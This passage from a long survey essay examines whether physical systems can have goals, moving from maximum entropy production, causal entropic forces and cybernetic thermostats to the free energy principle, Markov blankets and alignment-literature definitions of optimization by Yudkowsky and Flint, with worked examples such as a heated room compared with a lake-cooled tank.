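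Later papers undermined the second result. Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker showed in 2007 that an error invalidates the 2005 derivation far from equilibrium, where people wanted to use it. Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, found that the 2003 derivation leads to minimum entropy production when flows are proportional to forces, and that the main argument of 2005 works only in that regime. *Comment on an information theoretic approach* (2010) finds a fundamental problem in the analysis underlying both derivations. A simpler difficulty is that the entropy of a distribution over paths is not the entropy that the system produces along them, so maximizing one need not maximize the other. Polettini (2013) mentions this in passing in *Fact-Checking Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime*.

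### Objections to the principle itself

A failed derivation does not refute a principle, but John Ross, Alexandru Corlan and Stefan Müller challenged the principle directly in 2012, using simple chemical and physical systems as counterexamples. They argued that deterministic laws already fix how a large system behaves, leaving nothing for an extra principle to determine, and that thermodynamic constraints do not determine reaction rates. The first argument does not show that the principle is false, because a redundant principle is false only if it contradicts the laws. Stationary action, for example, is redundant given Newton's law but still true.

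Bruers constructs a circuit in which the steady state that dissipates the most power is not stable. One resistance depends on further variables that influence one another much as the populations in a food chain do, and the circuit has three steady states. With every constant in the equations set to 1 and a supply of 4 volts, these states dissipate 8, 10.7 and 12 watts, and only the 10.7-watt state is stable.

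Polettini distinguishes five meanings of "maximum entropy production" and concentrates on the least controversial, which the engineer Hans Ziegler proposed. In Ziegler's version, each force is proportional to the rate at which entropy production grows with the matching flow, and the same factor applies to every force. This works near equilibrium, where it amounts to the known symmetry that one force drives a second flow as strongly as the second force drives the first flow. It fails even for two unconnected water pipes, one with smooth flow and one with turbulent flow. The pressure loss is proportional to the flow in the first pipe and to the square of the flow in the second, so the common factor would have to be both 1/2 and 1/3.

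Ziegler's principle compares a real material with imaginary ones that would respond differently to the same forces. Even where it holds, it does not imply that currents tend to increase entropy production. Disturbing the currents in the same material raises entropy production, which then falls as the currents settle. This seems the strongest objection to reading a goal into the principle, because a tendency has to show up in what a system does over time.

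Some defenders reply that the counterexamples lie outside the principle's scope. *Entropy Production and Morphological Transitions in Nonequilibrium Processes* (2010) tries to reconcile maximum entropy production with Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production: flows follow Ziegler's maximum principle for the forces present at the time, but they gradually reduce any force that is free to change, so entropy production falls to its minimum. *Fluctuations, Trajectory Entropy, and Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production* (2011) treats the principle as a generalization from experiments, similar in status to the second law. It also acknowledges that the principle would be called into question if a system under a fixed force were found whose most probable regime had the smallest entropy production.

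Dewar defended the principle differently in a 2009 paper subtitled "Don't Shoot the Messenger". He treated it as an algorithm that translates physical assumptions into predictions, so a wrong prediction counts against the assumptions rather than the principle. This position is coherent, but it makes the principle a special case of Jaynes's rule and gives up the claim that the atmosphere itself tends to maximize entropy production.

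### The evidence in 2026

The dispute was still open in November 2026. Han and colleagues, who favour a version of the principle, describe entropy-production maximization as "not generally accepted" and attribute this to inconsistent formulations and a shortage of precise experiments. Their experiment uses silver flakes suspended in alcohol between two electrodes. A fixed voltage drives current through the suspension and a resistor in series. The electric field pulls the flakes into a conducting chain, and the current jumps. In 21 runs where a chain formed, the final current averaged 96.6% of the maximum the resistor allowed. When the researchers connected two samples in parallel, usually only one grew a chain, because the first chain lowered the voltage across both.

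Total entropy production approached its maximum in these runs, but production inside the sample first rose and then fell. At 96.6% of the maximum current, the sample dissipates only about 13% of its maximum possible power. Han and colleagues reasonably conclude that any such principle has to specify which system's entropy production it refers to.

The fixed voltage matters at least as much. Total power is voltage times current, so at a fixed voltage, anything that lowers the sample's resistance raises the power. If the source supplied a fixed current instead, the same chain would reduce the total power. The experiment is good evidence that one conducting structure can deprive another of the voltage it needs to form. It is weaker evidence for a general law, since the pull of the electric field on the flakes already explains why the resistance drops. In some tests with silver nanowires, no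 chain formed because the wires sank to the bottom before they could connect.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a maximum that concerns the future. They start from the present state X and consider every path that the system might follow over a period τ. The more varied these paths are, the higher the state's causal path entropy:

S_c(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X) d(path).

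They then add a force that pushes the system towards states where this quantity is higher,

F = T_c ∇S_c,

where T_c sets the strength of the push. In short, the system moves to wherever it keeps the most options open.

They simulated four systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole upright and kept it balanced, since a pole can easily reach any other angle from there. In a puzzle based on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which freed a third disc from inside. In the last simulation, two discs in separate compartments pulled an object within reach by pushing down together on the two handles of a string. The interesting behaviour appeared only if the force was strong enough and τ long enough. For the pole, τ had to exceed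 the time the pole would take to swing through half a circle.

The causal entropic force pushes a particle away from walls it has not yet reached, whereas a wall affects a real particle in a box only when the particle hits it. This difference weakens the impression that the results show purpose emerging from thermodynamics, even though nobody programmed the discs to free or fetch anything. Stationary action also refers to a whole path, but Newton's law gives the same motion from the forces at each moment. Known physics has no such substitute for the causal entropic force. The simulation has to work out where the system could go over the whole period τ before it can calculate the direction of the current push. One could store the results in a table and use it to move the particle, but something would still have to compute the entries.

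Critics made this point at once. The science writer Philip Ball reports in a blog post that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis complained that the physics is "made up". In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) accepts that the rule lets particles look ahead, but defends it as a "what if" exercise of the kind physicists often find useful. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) calls the models descriptive rather than explanatory and notes that they give no evidence that such a force exists.

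Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that the published equations should produce no force in the simpler examples. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. The random kicks in these simulations are equally strong everywhere, so each step contributes the same amount wherever the system starts, even when there are elastic collisions with the walls. The total is therefore the same for all starting points, and its gradient, and so the force, is zero. Kappen allows that unobserved variables might restore a force in the tool-use and cooperation puzzles, but not for the particle or the pole. If Kappen is right, the behaviour of the particle and the pole must come from how the simulation estimated or counted the paths.

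Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a real agent could follow their rule by learning a model of its world and sampling possible futures from it. Later work has mostly taken this route. In *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025), a "cognitive agent" estimates the causal path entropy at its location and moves in the direction that increases it. The agents in *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics* (2026) observe their neighbours and choose among five moves, each of which leads to a tree of future positions. Because the agent itself now looks ahead, the foresight is no longer mysterious. But then the agent's planning explains its behaviour, and path entropy is only the score it uses to plan.

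*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) also interprets the principle without any force, as a claim about an observer's knowledge. An observer who is as uncertain as possible about which future path an animal will take can still infer something about its next move, because some moves lead to many more paths than others. This is Jaynes's rule again, and it can predict a flock without attributing foresight to the birds.

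### Attempts to ground purpose in dissipation

Some theorists go further and identify purpose with entropy production. The best-developed version is Rod Swenson's "law of maximum entropy production", according to which a system takes whichever available path increases entropy fastest. On this view, order arises because it speeds up dissipation. For example, a layer of liquid heated from below forms regular convection cells, which carry heat faster than conduction does. Swenson regards the striving of organisms as a case of the same tendency. In support, he cites Clausius's statement that the entropy of the world "strives" toward a maximum.

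Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, object that this gives a convection cell and an animal the same goal, so the goal cannot explain what is distinctive about the animal. Under the laws of thermodynamics, only energy differences that exist here and now can favour one path over another, whereas animals often forgo an immediate gain for a later one. An organism that dissipated its free energy as fast as possible would also soon die.

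Swenson concedes that living things resist the fastest local dissipation, but argues that they use stored energy and information to reach sources they could not otherwise reach, which increases dissipation in the long run. Froese and colleagues answer that this leaves the origin of the stored energy unexplained, and that a future increase in dissipation cannot determine which path a system takes now. The region and length of time over which to add up the entropy are also unclear. Numerical evidence is mixed. Froese and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which some systems with several stable states favoured the one with the highest entropy production, and work from 2016 with counterexamples.

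Such claims continue to appear. *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics for the Birth and Evolution* (2025) applies the principle to the origin of life, and *External Entropy Production and Human Evolution toward Multi-body Life* (2026) extends it to human evolution by including the entropy that people produce outside their bodies. Both papers assume the principle, so their conclusions are no more secure than it is.

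*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) argues that motivation in living things is entropy maximization under constraints, a description meant to cover causal entropic forces, the free energy principle and several other theories of intrinsic motivation. On this account, digital AI systems lack real motivation because their hardware suppresses the random fluctuations that living bodies exploit. Kiefer admits that this notion of agency is so minimal that it seems "to rule nothing out", since every physical system fluctuates. Only the constraints would then distinguish an animal from a warm inanimate object.

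A more modest connection between entropy and agency looks sounder. *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022) argues that the world's entropy gradient creates opportunities to use information to guide behaviour. An agent needs the gradient to act, but its goal is a separate matter. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at its set temperature partly by switching off the heater, which produces entropy whenever it runs.

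## Thermostats, resting states and degrees of goal-directedness

A thermostat works by negative feedback. A sensor measures the room's temperature and the heater responds to the gap between that and the dial setting, so a change in temperature triggers a response that opposes it. In the 1940s the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, argued that negative feedback is all scientists need to mean by "teleology". If they were right, a thermostat has a purpose in the same sense as a cat does, and it is hard to say why a ball in a valley does not have one too.

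### Purpose as error correction

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to a wartime project in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state and a desired one.

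In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classify behaviour without looking inside the object. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A target-seeking torpedo meets all these criteria. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful, because it has no final condition to reach. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but lacks feedback, because it is too quick for any correction.

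On this account a purpose does not have to act backwards in time, because the heater responds to the present error, which is an ordinary cause. The thrown ball, the satellite and the light ray do not count as goal-directed, because nothing corrects their paths. Neither does the ball in the valley, because its energy comes from whoever pushed it.

The energy test gives odd results in other cases too. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a soaring bird as passive because the energy it controls stays outside it, which implies that a vulture gliding toward a carcass has no purpose. A thermostat doesn't supply heat either, so only the thermostat and heater together could be active. If the heater runs on mains electricity, the system may have to include the power station as well.

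In *Design for a Brain*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) defines goal-seeking without an energy test. He calls a state a resting state if a system released there stays there. A stable system returns to its resting state after a disturbance. A pendulum pushed to the right develops a force to the left, and vice versa, so a medieval scientist would have said that it "seeks the centre". Ashby accepts "goal-seeking" as a description of any stable system, provided that nobody reads metaphysics into it.

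Ashby then extends the idea to animals. He calls behaviour adaptive if it keeps essential variables, such as blood sugar and body temperature, within the limits that survival requires. A kitten may walk into the first fire it meets, but an experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire burns higher or lower. The cat's behaviour is far more complicated than the pendulum's, but in Ashby's terms both are cases of stability.

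### A heated room and an unheated tank

Suppose that a room loses heat to the outdoors in proportion to the temperature difference, while a controller adds heat in proportion to how far the room is below 20 °C:

dT/dt = −k(T − T_out) + K(20 − T).

Here T is the room's temperature, T_out is the outdoor temperature, k is 0.1 per hour and K is 0.9 per hour. (Many household thermostats simply switch the heater on and off, but a smooth response is easier to calculate.) The temperature stops changing when the two terms cancel, at

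T* = (kT_out + 20K)/(k + K).

The room settles at 19 °C when it is 10 °C outside and at 18 °C when it is 0 °C outside. After a disturbance, it returns about 63% of the way to its settling temperature in an hour. Without the controller, this would take ten hours, and the room would settle at the outdoor temperature.

Now take a sealed tank of air with no heater. Most of its surface touches a large lake that stays at 20 °C, and the rest touches the outdoor air. If heat passes through the lake side nine times as easily as through the air side, the tank can obey

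dT/dt = 0.1(T_out − T) + 0.9(20 − T).

This is the same equation, so the tank settles at 19 °C and 18 °C in the same weather and recovers from disturbances at the same speed. An observer could not work out which system has a controller from a record of the two temperatures, however long.

More precise control would not distinguish the room from the tank. With K at 9.9, the room would settle at 19.9 °C when it is 10 °C outside, but a tank in better thermal contact with the lake would settle at the same temperature. A mixture of ice and water stays at 0 °C with no offset until the ice has melted.

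The room also never reaches 20 °C when it is 10 °C outside, so an observer who saw it only on such days would take 19 °C for its goal. By comparing days with different outdoor temperatures, the observer could work out that the room settles at T* = 18 + 0.1T_out. This equals the outdoor temperature only at 20 °C, which is the setting on the dial. But the same reasoning gives 20 °C for the tank, where the number is just the temperature of a lake.

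Experiments can distinguish the tank from the room, for example by tracing where each gets its heat. When it is 10 °C outside, each needs enough heat to offset cooling of 0.9 °C per hour. The tank gets this heat by conduction from something warmer, while the room gets it from fuel or electricity, and the sensor only determines how much.

Another test is to interfere with the heater or its sensor. If someone packs the sensor in a cold wrap that holds it at 10 °C, the controller keeps adding 9 °C per hour, and the room warms toward 100 °C if the heater is powerful enough. The tank has no separate sensor to interfere with. If an electrician connects the controller backwards, so that it cools the room whenever the room is too cold, a room at 19 °C starts to cool at 1.8 °C per hour, and the cooling accelerates. Turning the tank's wall around changes nothing, because heat flows from hot to cold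 through it either way. Ashby describes a general method of this kind, which is to hold all but two variables fixed, change one of those two, and see whether the other responds.

A movable set point is not enough to show that a system is goal-directed. Turning the dial to 22 °C brings the room from 19 °C to 20.8 °C, and Ashby shows a chart in which the temperature of a bath follows its control setting as if that were a goal. But the tank's temperature would follow the lake's in the same way, and a pendulum's resting position follows its pivot. The difference is in the energy required. Turning a dial takes almost none, because the dial carries a signal, while warming a lake by two degrees takes an enormous amount.

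### Nagel's search for a further condition

The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted a definition of goal-directedness that would include regulators and exclude pendulums. His definition rests on two properties, which Tugby (2024) sets out in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon chasing its prey has both properties, but so do the heated room, the tank and a marble in a bowl.

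Nagel knew this, and conceded that a label which applied to nearly every process would be superfluous. He also knew that teleological wording is easy to supply. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he pointed out that extremal principles let physicists state classical mechanics in such language, and used this to argue against the claim that teleological explanation is special to biology.

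His remedy was to require that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries several readings of this condition and finds counterexamples to each. If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band counts as goal-directed, since the band's length varies with the temperature. If the system must have two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet still counts. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnet, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90% water, because each responds to the blood and not to the other.

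In Nagel's last version, the balance between disturbance and correction must come from how the system is built, not from laws of nature alone. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that reduces the steam supply when an engine speeds up. Once someone disconnects the governor, the engine's speed no longer affects the position of the weights. Bedau replies that smashing the bowl also breaks the link between disturbance and correction for the marble. He concludes that the approach fails because it tries to do without values.

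That conclusion may be too quick, because the governor and the heated room differ from the bowl. In each of them, one part registers the error and uses it to regulate a separate supply of energy. In the bowl, the slope that "registers" the marble's displacement also pushes it back. Requiring something like this separation would exclude all the pendulums above and keep the kidneys. It would also admit the thermostat, so it defines a controller, and anyone who thinks purpose requires more than control still has to say what else is needed.

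It is also hard to identify a goal when the behavior fails to achieve it. Tugby discusses a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouch alone does not show whether the cat is after a mouse or a bird. Tugby finds that the obvious ways of defining the cat's goal by what it would have done, such as chasing a mouse if one had appeared, either meet counterexamples or become empty. For the room, an engineer can at least open the controller and find the 20 °C setting.

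### One scale for marbles and minds

In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, Chris Fields and the biologist Michael Levin replace the boundary with a scale. Their "continuum of agency" has systems that can only roll down a hill at one end and minds at the other. A system's place on it depends on how well the system gets around in some space of possibilities, which can be ordinary space or the space of shapes a growing body could take. A marble stops in the first dip it enters, even if there is a deeper one beyond the next ridge. Fields and Levin suggest that the ability to avoid such traps could become a formal measure of a system's IQ in that space.

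A scale avoids the need to decide exactly where agency begins, but the marble's score still depends on which problem space the observer has in mind, and Fields and Levin accept that problem spaces depend on the observer. A threshold also tends to reappear on such scales. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) grade a thermostat, a self-driving car, a robotic gripper, a language model and a human by how they choose actions, model outcomes and adapt, but then rule out the thermostat because it cannot adapt.

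Fields and Levin propose free energy as a common measure. Free energy here is a statistical quantity whose formula resembles one from thermodynamics. It is based on surprisal, −ln p(o), which is large when an observation o is improbable. Suppose a lizard's model of its surroundings gives an 80% chance of being in sunlight, a 90% chance of warm skin in the sun and a 20% chance of warm skin in the shade. Warm skin then has a probability of 0.76 and a surprisal of 0.27, while cold skin has a probability of 0.24 and a surprisal of 1.43.

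Let q(s) be the lizard's current belief about the hidden cause s, here sun or shade. The free energy is

F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)],

where D measures how far the belief is from the one that the model and the observation together support. D is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If the lizard's skin turns cold while it still gives sunlight 80%, F is 1.89. Revising the belief to the correct 33% lowers F to 1.43. If the lizard then moves into the sun, its skin warms up, and once its belief has caught up F is 0.27. So there are two ways to reduce free energy: perception, which changes the belief, and action, which changes the observation. The combination goes by the name of active inference.

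The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle extends this picture beyond animals. Anything that lasts spends most of its time in its characteristic states, so those states have low surprisal under probabilities taken from its own long-run behaviour. One can then describe the thing as if it minimized free energy, and its interior as if it held beliefs about the exterior. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) likens the principle to those of least action and maximum entropy, and applies it to "any physical thing that exists".

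Even the heated room satisfies this principle. If small random disturbances are added to its equation, its temperatures over time form a bell curve centred on T*. The slope of ln p is then proportional to −(T − T*), which is the pull that the equation gives, so on average the room always moves toward lower surprisal. The tank has the same equation and bell curve, so it does too. At this level, the principle restates the fact that each system tends to return to where it usually is.

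### Temporal depth

Some defenders of the principle agree that this is not enough for agency, and also require temporal depth. A model has temporal depth if it covers what would happen later under different actions. A cup of tea cools at a rate that depends only on its present temperature and that of its surroundings, so explaining its cooling requires no such model. A person who finds the tea too hot can compare what would happen if they added milk, waited or took a careful sip.

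In the theory, each of these plans has an expected free energy, which is its expected penalty minus the information it is expected to yield. The penalty is high if the plan is likely to lead to outcomes that the person's model treats as improbable, such as a scalded tongue. The sip might have the lowest expected free energy even though it hardly cools the tea, because it reveals the temperature. On this view, people can have goals, but the weather and natural selection cannot, because they respond to present conditions without modelling the consequences of alternatives.

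For systems at the shallow end of the scale, the theory again uses concepts from mechanics. If random disturbances are small enough, a system follows its most probable path, which proponents describe as a path of least action. For the noisy room, the action of a path is proportional to the accumulated squared difference between the actual rate of temperature change and the rate given by the equation. Unlike an oscillator's mechanical action, this action is least on the true path, but only because it is zero whenever the temperature follows the equation. Agents may also follow such paths, but they differ from simpler systems because their models include their own future actions.

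Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed a similar ranking in 1943. An amoeba follows a source without anticipating its movement, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Hitting a moving target with a stone requires more prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

Behaviour that looks predictive does not prove that a system has a predictive model, though. A missile can intercept a moving target by steering to keep it in a constant direction, without ever computing a future position. By contrast, a heating controller that reads the weather forecast, compares several schedules and starts the boiler before a cold spell has some temporal depth, so it seems right to rank it above an ordinary thermostat. But that ranking depends on what happens inside the controller, which may be left out of a theory whose only test is whether someone can interpret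 the system as making inferences.

### Whether the principle excludes anything

The most detailed technical criticism is that the principle's derivation fails for many of the systems it was supposed to cover, not that the principle fits too many systems. The derivation needs a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states that separates a thing's interior from its exterior. Given the state of the blanket, the interior provides no further information about the exterior. Sensory states in the blanket carry influence inward, and active states carry it outward.

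*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) shows that the literature uses two definitions of the blanket, neither of which implies the other. One concerns which variables directly influence which, and the other concerns statistical independence in the long run. The paper also gives a counterexample to the original claim that one can always rewrite the motion of the interior as a reduction of free energy, with beliefs that depend only on the internal states. If the beliefs may also depend on the blanket, the claim becomes true but trivial, because one can define the beliefs to be the correct ones.

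Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that some of these points are correct but that none "confound" the principle. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the flaws can be repaired, and exempt work that assumes a free-energy-minimizing agent from the start. Their criticism applies to attempts to find agents in a physical process that nobody has labelled, which a detector of goals would also have to do.

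Strict blankets may be rare in living things, which are out of equilibrium. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) uses two standard models to question whether sparse connections are enough to produce a blanket in such systems. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) defends the principle with a result that the chance of finding a blanket approaches 1 as a system gains variables, but this result uses "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. If nearly every large system has a soft blanket, finding one is little evidence that the system is an agent.

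In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2020), Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues identify a similar dilemma. Their "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a tool for statistical inference. It has solid support, but it is part of a model and can settle few philosophical questions. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment, and it could settle more, but only with strong extra assumptions. *The empire strikes back* (2021) answers that both are the same construct in different mathematical settings, and that the principle can be a useful instrument without any claim that the boundaries are real. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it gives up the hope that the mathematics will reveal which things are agents.

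*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) adds that overly flexible definitions blur the difference between observing a system and intervening in it. The room and the tank, for example, look alike to an observer who only watches them but different to one who moves the sensor.

### Goals that belong to the system itself

Other critics think that accounts based on feedback and free energy both leave out where the goal comes from. *A Matter of Time* argues that an organism differs from a flame or a thermostat because it continually rebuilds the structures that keep it going. People give a thermostat its purpose, whereas the parts of an organism have theirs because they help maintain the system they depend on.

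Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, use the heart as an example. The liver and lungs depend on the heart to pump at a suitable rate, and the heart depends on them. This mutual dependence sets a standard by which the heart can succeed or fail, without an observer having to supply one. A thermostat, by contrast, is no worse off when it fails and the room gets cold.

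They count behaviour as teleological only if the system starts the action in relation to a goal, adjusts it when disturbances arise, and ends it in a way that makes sense, by registering success, persisting or giving up. A thermostat clearly adjusts to disturbances. Switching off at the set temperature is arguably a crude form of ending the action sensibly, but nothing in the device connects that temperature to any further goal of its own.

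Self-maintenance needs a careful definition, because a candle flame also maintains itself in a way, by melting and vaporizing the wax it burns. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish simple cases, such as vortices and convection cells, from living systems, which also produce their own parts and actively separate themselves from their surroundings, for instance with a membrane. *A Matter of Time* reserves "agency" for systems that also use anticipation arising from their own organization to adjust how they interact with their environment.

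These accounts have a principled reason to exclude the thermostat, the tank and the marble, but they also exclude much else, including AlphaGo's policy network, which does not repair its hardware and has no part that depends on winning at Go. Barandiaran and Rama allow norms that rest on a web of mutually reinforcing habits instead of metabolism, but a network whose weights stay fixed after training does not sustain its habits by exercising them.

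Whether a goal is a system's own is therefore a separate question from whether the system reliably brings something about. A target-seeking torpedo has no stake in hitting a ship, and is destroyed if it does. But the torpedo's ability to correct its course matters much more to the ship's crew than whether it has a stake in the outcome.

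## Optimization as movement toward a small set of states

Two definitions from the alignment literature depend only on whether a result reliably comes about, not on whether the system has a stake in it. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed measuring optimization by how improbable its results are. In 2020 Alex Flint proposed defining it as movement toward target states.

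### Improbability in bits

Yudkowsky introduced the measure in *Optimization* and developed it in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a rule for how much each outcome counts. If there are finitely many outcomes, one can simply count them. Let P be the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred. The optimization power is then

log₂(1/P) bits.

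A process that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits.

Suppose a ball comes to rest within 5 millimetres of the lowest point of a valley 10 metres wide. If lower resting places rank higher and every position across the valley counts equally, P is about 1/1,000 and the ball scores about 10 bits. But a thrown ball can score just as well if someone looks at where it landed and ranks that spot highest. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that produces a random-looking sequence of 30 flips. If a mind wanted exactly that sequence, it exerted 30 bits of optimization. The proposed safeguard is that a hypothesis about what a process wants must shorten the total description of the observations, counting the hypothesis itself. Stating the desired sequence takes as many bits as reporting the flips, so the hypothesis doesn't shorten the description.

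The safeguard probably excludes the ball in the valley too, because "balls roll downhill" is a simpler description that predicts the same thing. The ball would then have 10 bits of optimization power without being worth describing as an optimizer. Yudkowsky accepts that this judgment depends on what the observer already knows.

A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimizer than it looks. A commenter on the second post imagines knowing that any optimizer present would exert at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though the probability of doing that well by chance is only 1 in 1,024. The score also ignores effort, so trying every possibility can earn the same score as insight. To measure intelligence, Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used.

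### Flint's definition and its verdicts

Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. Its first example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program runs, later steps correct it. With Flint's step size, each step near the answer removes about 1.6% of the remaining error, whatever its cause.

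Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can represent, but it is smaller than that. Overwriting the estimate with −1 makes the program settle on minus the square root of two, and overwriting it with 100 makes the estimates diverge. The definition still holds because it allows any basin to have a boundary.

The essay applies the definition to several physical systems:

| System | Flint's verdict | Flint's reason |
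|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Optimizing, weakly | It ends at the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even after a change of position or speed |
| Satellite in orbit | Not optimizing | After a push it stays in a new orbit |
| Moving billiard balls | Not optimizing | Shifting one ball changes where they come to rest |
| Capped bottle of water | Not optimizing | The water only stays where it was, and a molecule placed outside does not return |
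| Tree | Optimizing, robustly | It grows toward full size from a seed, or from a stump |
| Whole universe | Not optimizing, or extremely weakly | Almost all its possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy |

The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan, who used it in 2018 to challenge definitions that would count the cap as an optimizer because it confines the water to a small set of positions. Confinement is not enough under Flint's definition, because the water has to start inside the bottle, so the basin is no larger than the target.

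Flint uses three scales to grade the systems that pass. The first is robustness, meaning how many kinds of perturbation the system can absorb and how large they can be. A barrier on the slope stops a ball, but a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Adding the robot therefore makes the system more robust, although it also adds new ways to break the system, such as cutting the robot's wires.

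Duality is how clearly one can separate the part of a system that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. This is easy for a robot moving a vase but not for a tree. Filan asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person could not earn any without it. Flint thinks the question has no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

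The third scale, retargetability, measures whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells can make it move the vase to a different place, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is intermediate, because changing the shape of its leaves would require the same genetic edit in all its cells.

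A thermostat with its room passes Flint's test and scores reasonably well on duality and retargetability. An unheated tank beside a lake also passes, but its target is much harder to change, so retargetability separates the two systems. Retargetability does not single out agents, though, because a marble run with a small, light gate is as retargetable as the thermostat. A touch on the gate sends every later marble to a different tray.

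A reviewer commenting beneath the essay argues that the phrase "despite perturbations" is redundant, because a perturbation that leaves the system in its basin cannot stop it from reaching the target. This is true if the perturbation changes only the variables that define the basin. The reviewer's larger complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. A spreading infection or a climate in runaway warming also moves toward a predictable end, but an agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in.

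### Why frictionless motion has no basin

Flint's verdict on the satellite is an instance of a general theorem. Let H be a system's energy, written as a function of a position q and its momentum p. Without friction, they change according to Hamilton's equations,

q̇ = ∂H/∂p and ṗ = −∂H/∂q.

Now take a small cloud of possible states in phase space. The rate at which its volume grows, as a fraction of the volume, is

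∂q̇/∂q + ∂ṗ/∂p = ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q = 0.

So the volume stays the same. This is Liouville's theorem, and it holds for any number of positions and momenta.

If every state in a basin of finite volume has moved into the target, those states still fill the same volume. The target is therefore at least as large as the basin, but Flint's definition requires it to be smaller.

Friction adds a term −γp to the second equation, where γ is the friction rate. The sum then comes to −γ instead of zero, and a cloud of initial volume V₀ shrinks as

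V(t) = V₀e^(−γt).

For an oscillator with γ = 0.1 per second, the volume falls in one minute to e⁻⁶, or about 1/400, of its original value. The spreads in position and momentum each fall by a factor of about 20. An observer who knew only that the oscillator started somewhere in the original cloud now knows its state 8.7 bits more precisely, since log₂(e⁶) ≈ 8.7. In a real oscillator the shrinking stops at some point, because the air that slows the weight also jostles it, and the two effects eventually balance.

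The oscillator exports entropy as heat. If it starts with one joule of energy, it loses almost all of it to its surroundings within the minute. At 20 °C, that raises their entropy by about 0.0034 joules per kelvin, or 3.6 × 10²⁰ bits, while the oscillator's cloud of states lost only 8.7 bits.

Flint's definition sorts systems in almost the opposite way from the principle of stationary action. The thrown ball, the satellite and the light ray all have ordinary Lagrangians with no explicit dependence on time, but none of them meets the definition. The ball in the valley does, as do many other systems that settle into a resting state. Systems with friction can also have a Lagrangian, but only if it depends explicitly on time or includes an invented partner variable.

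The match is imperfect, because friction does not guarantee a small target. Friction also shrinks the phase-space volume of the billiard balls, but they can come to rest in almost any arrangement. Flint does not count them as an optimizing system because no particular arrangement survives a nudge. But the states in which every ball is motionless also form a set, which the balls reach after any nudge and which has zero volume in phase space. If the configuration includes velocities, the billiard balls do count as an optimizing system. The essay is also inconsistent about the satellite. It later gives an orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles onto, but the satellite does not settle onto its orbit.

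A frictionless system can still converge in some of its variables. Weights on identical ideal springs, released together from rest at different distances from the centre, all reach it after a quarter of a cycle, but at different speeds, so they immediately separate again. The density and temperature of the gas in its box stay converged for longer.

### The ball, the valley and the heat

Flint requires an optimizing system to be physically closed, so that nothing outside it does the optimizing. For the ball, the closed system includes the valley, whose atoms absorb the heat. If one counts every atom, Liouville's theorem applies to the ball and the valley together, so their target cannot be smaller than their basin.

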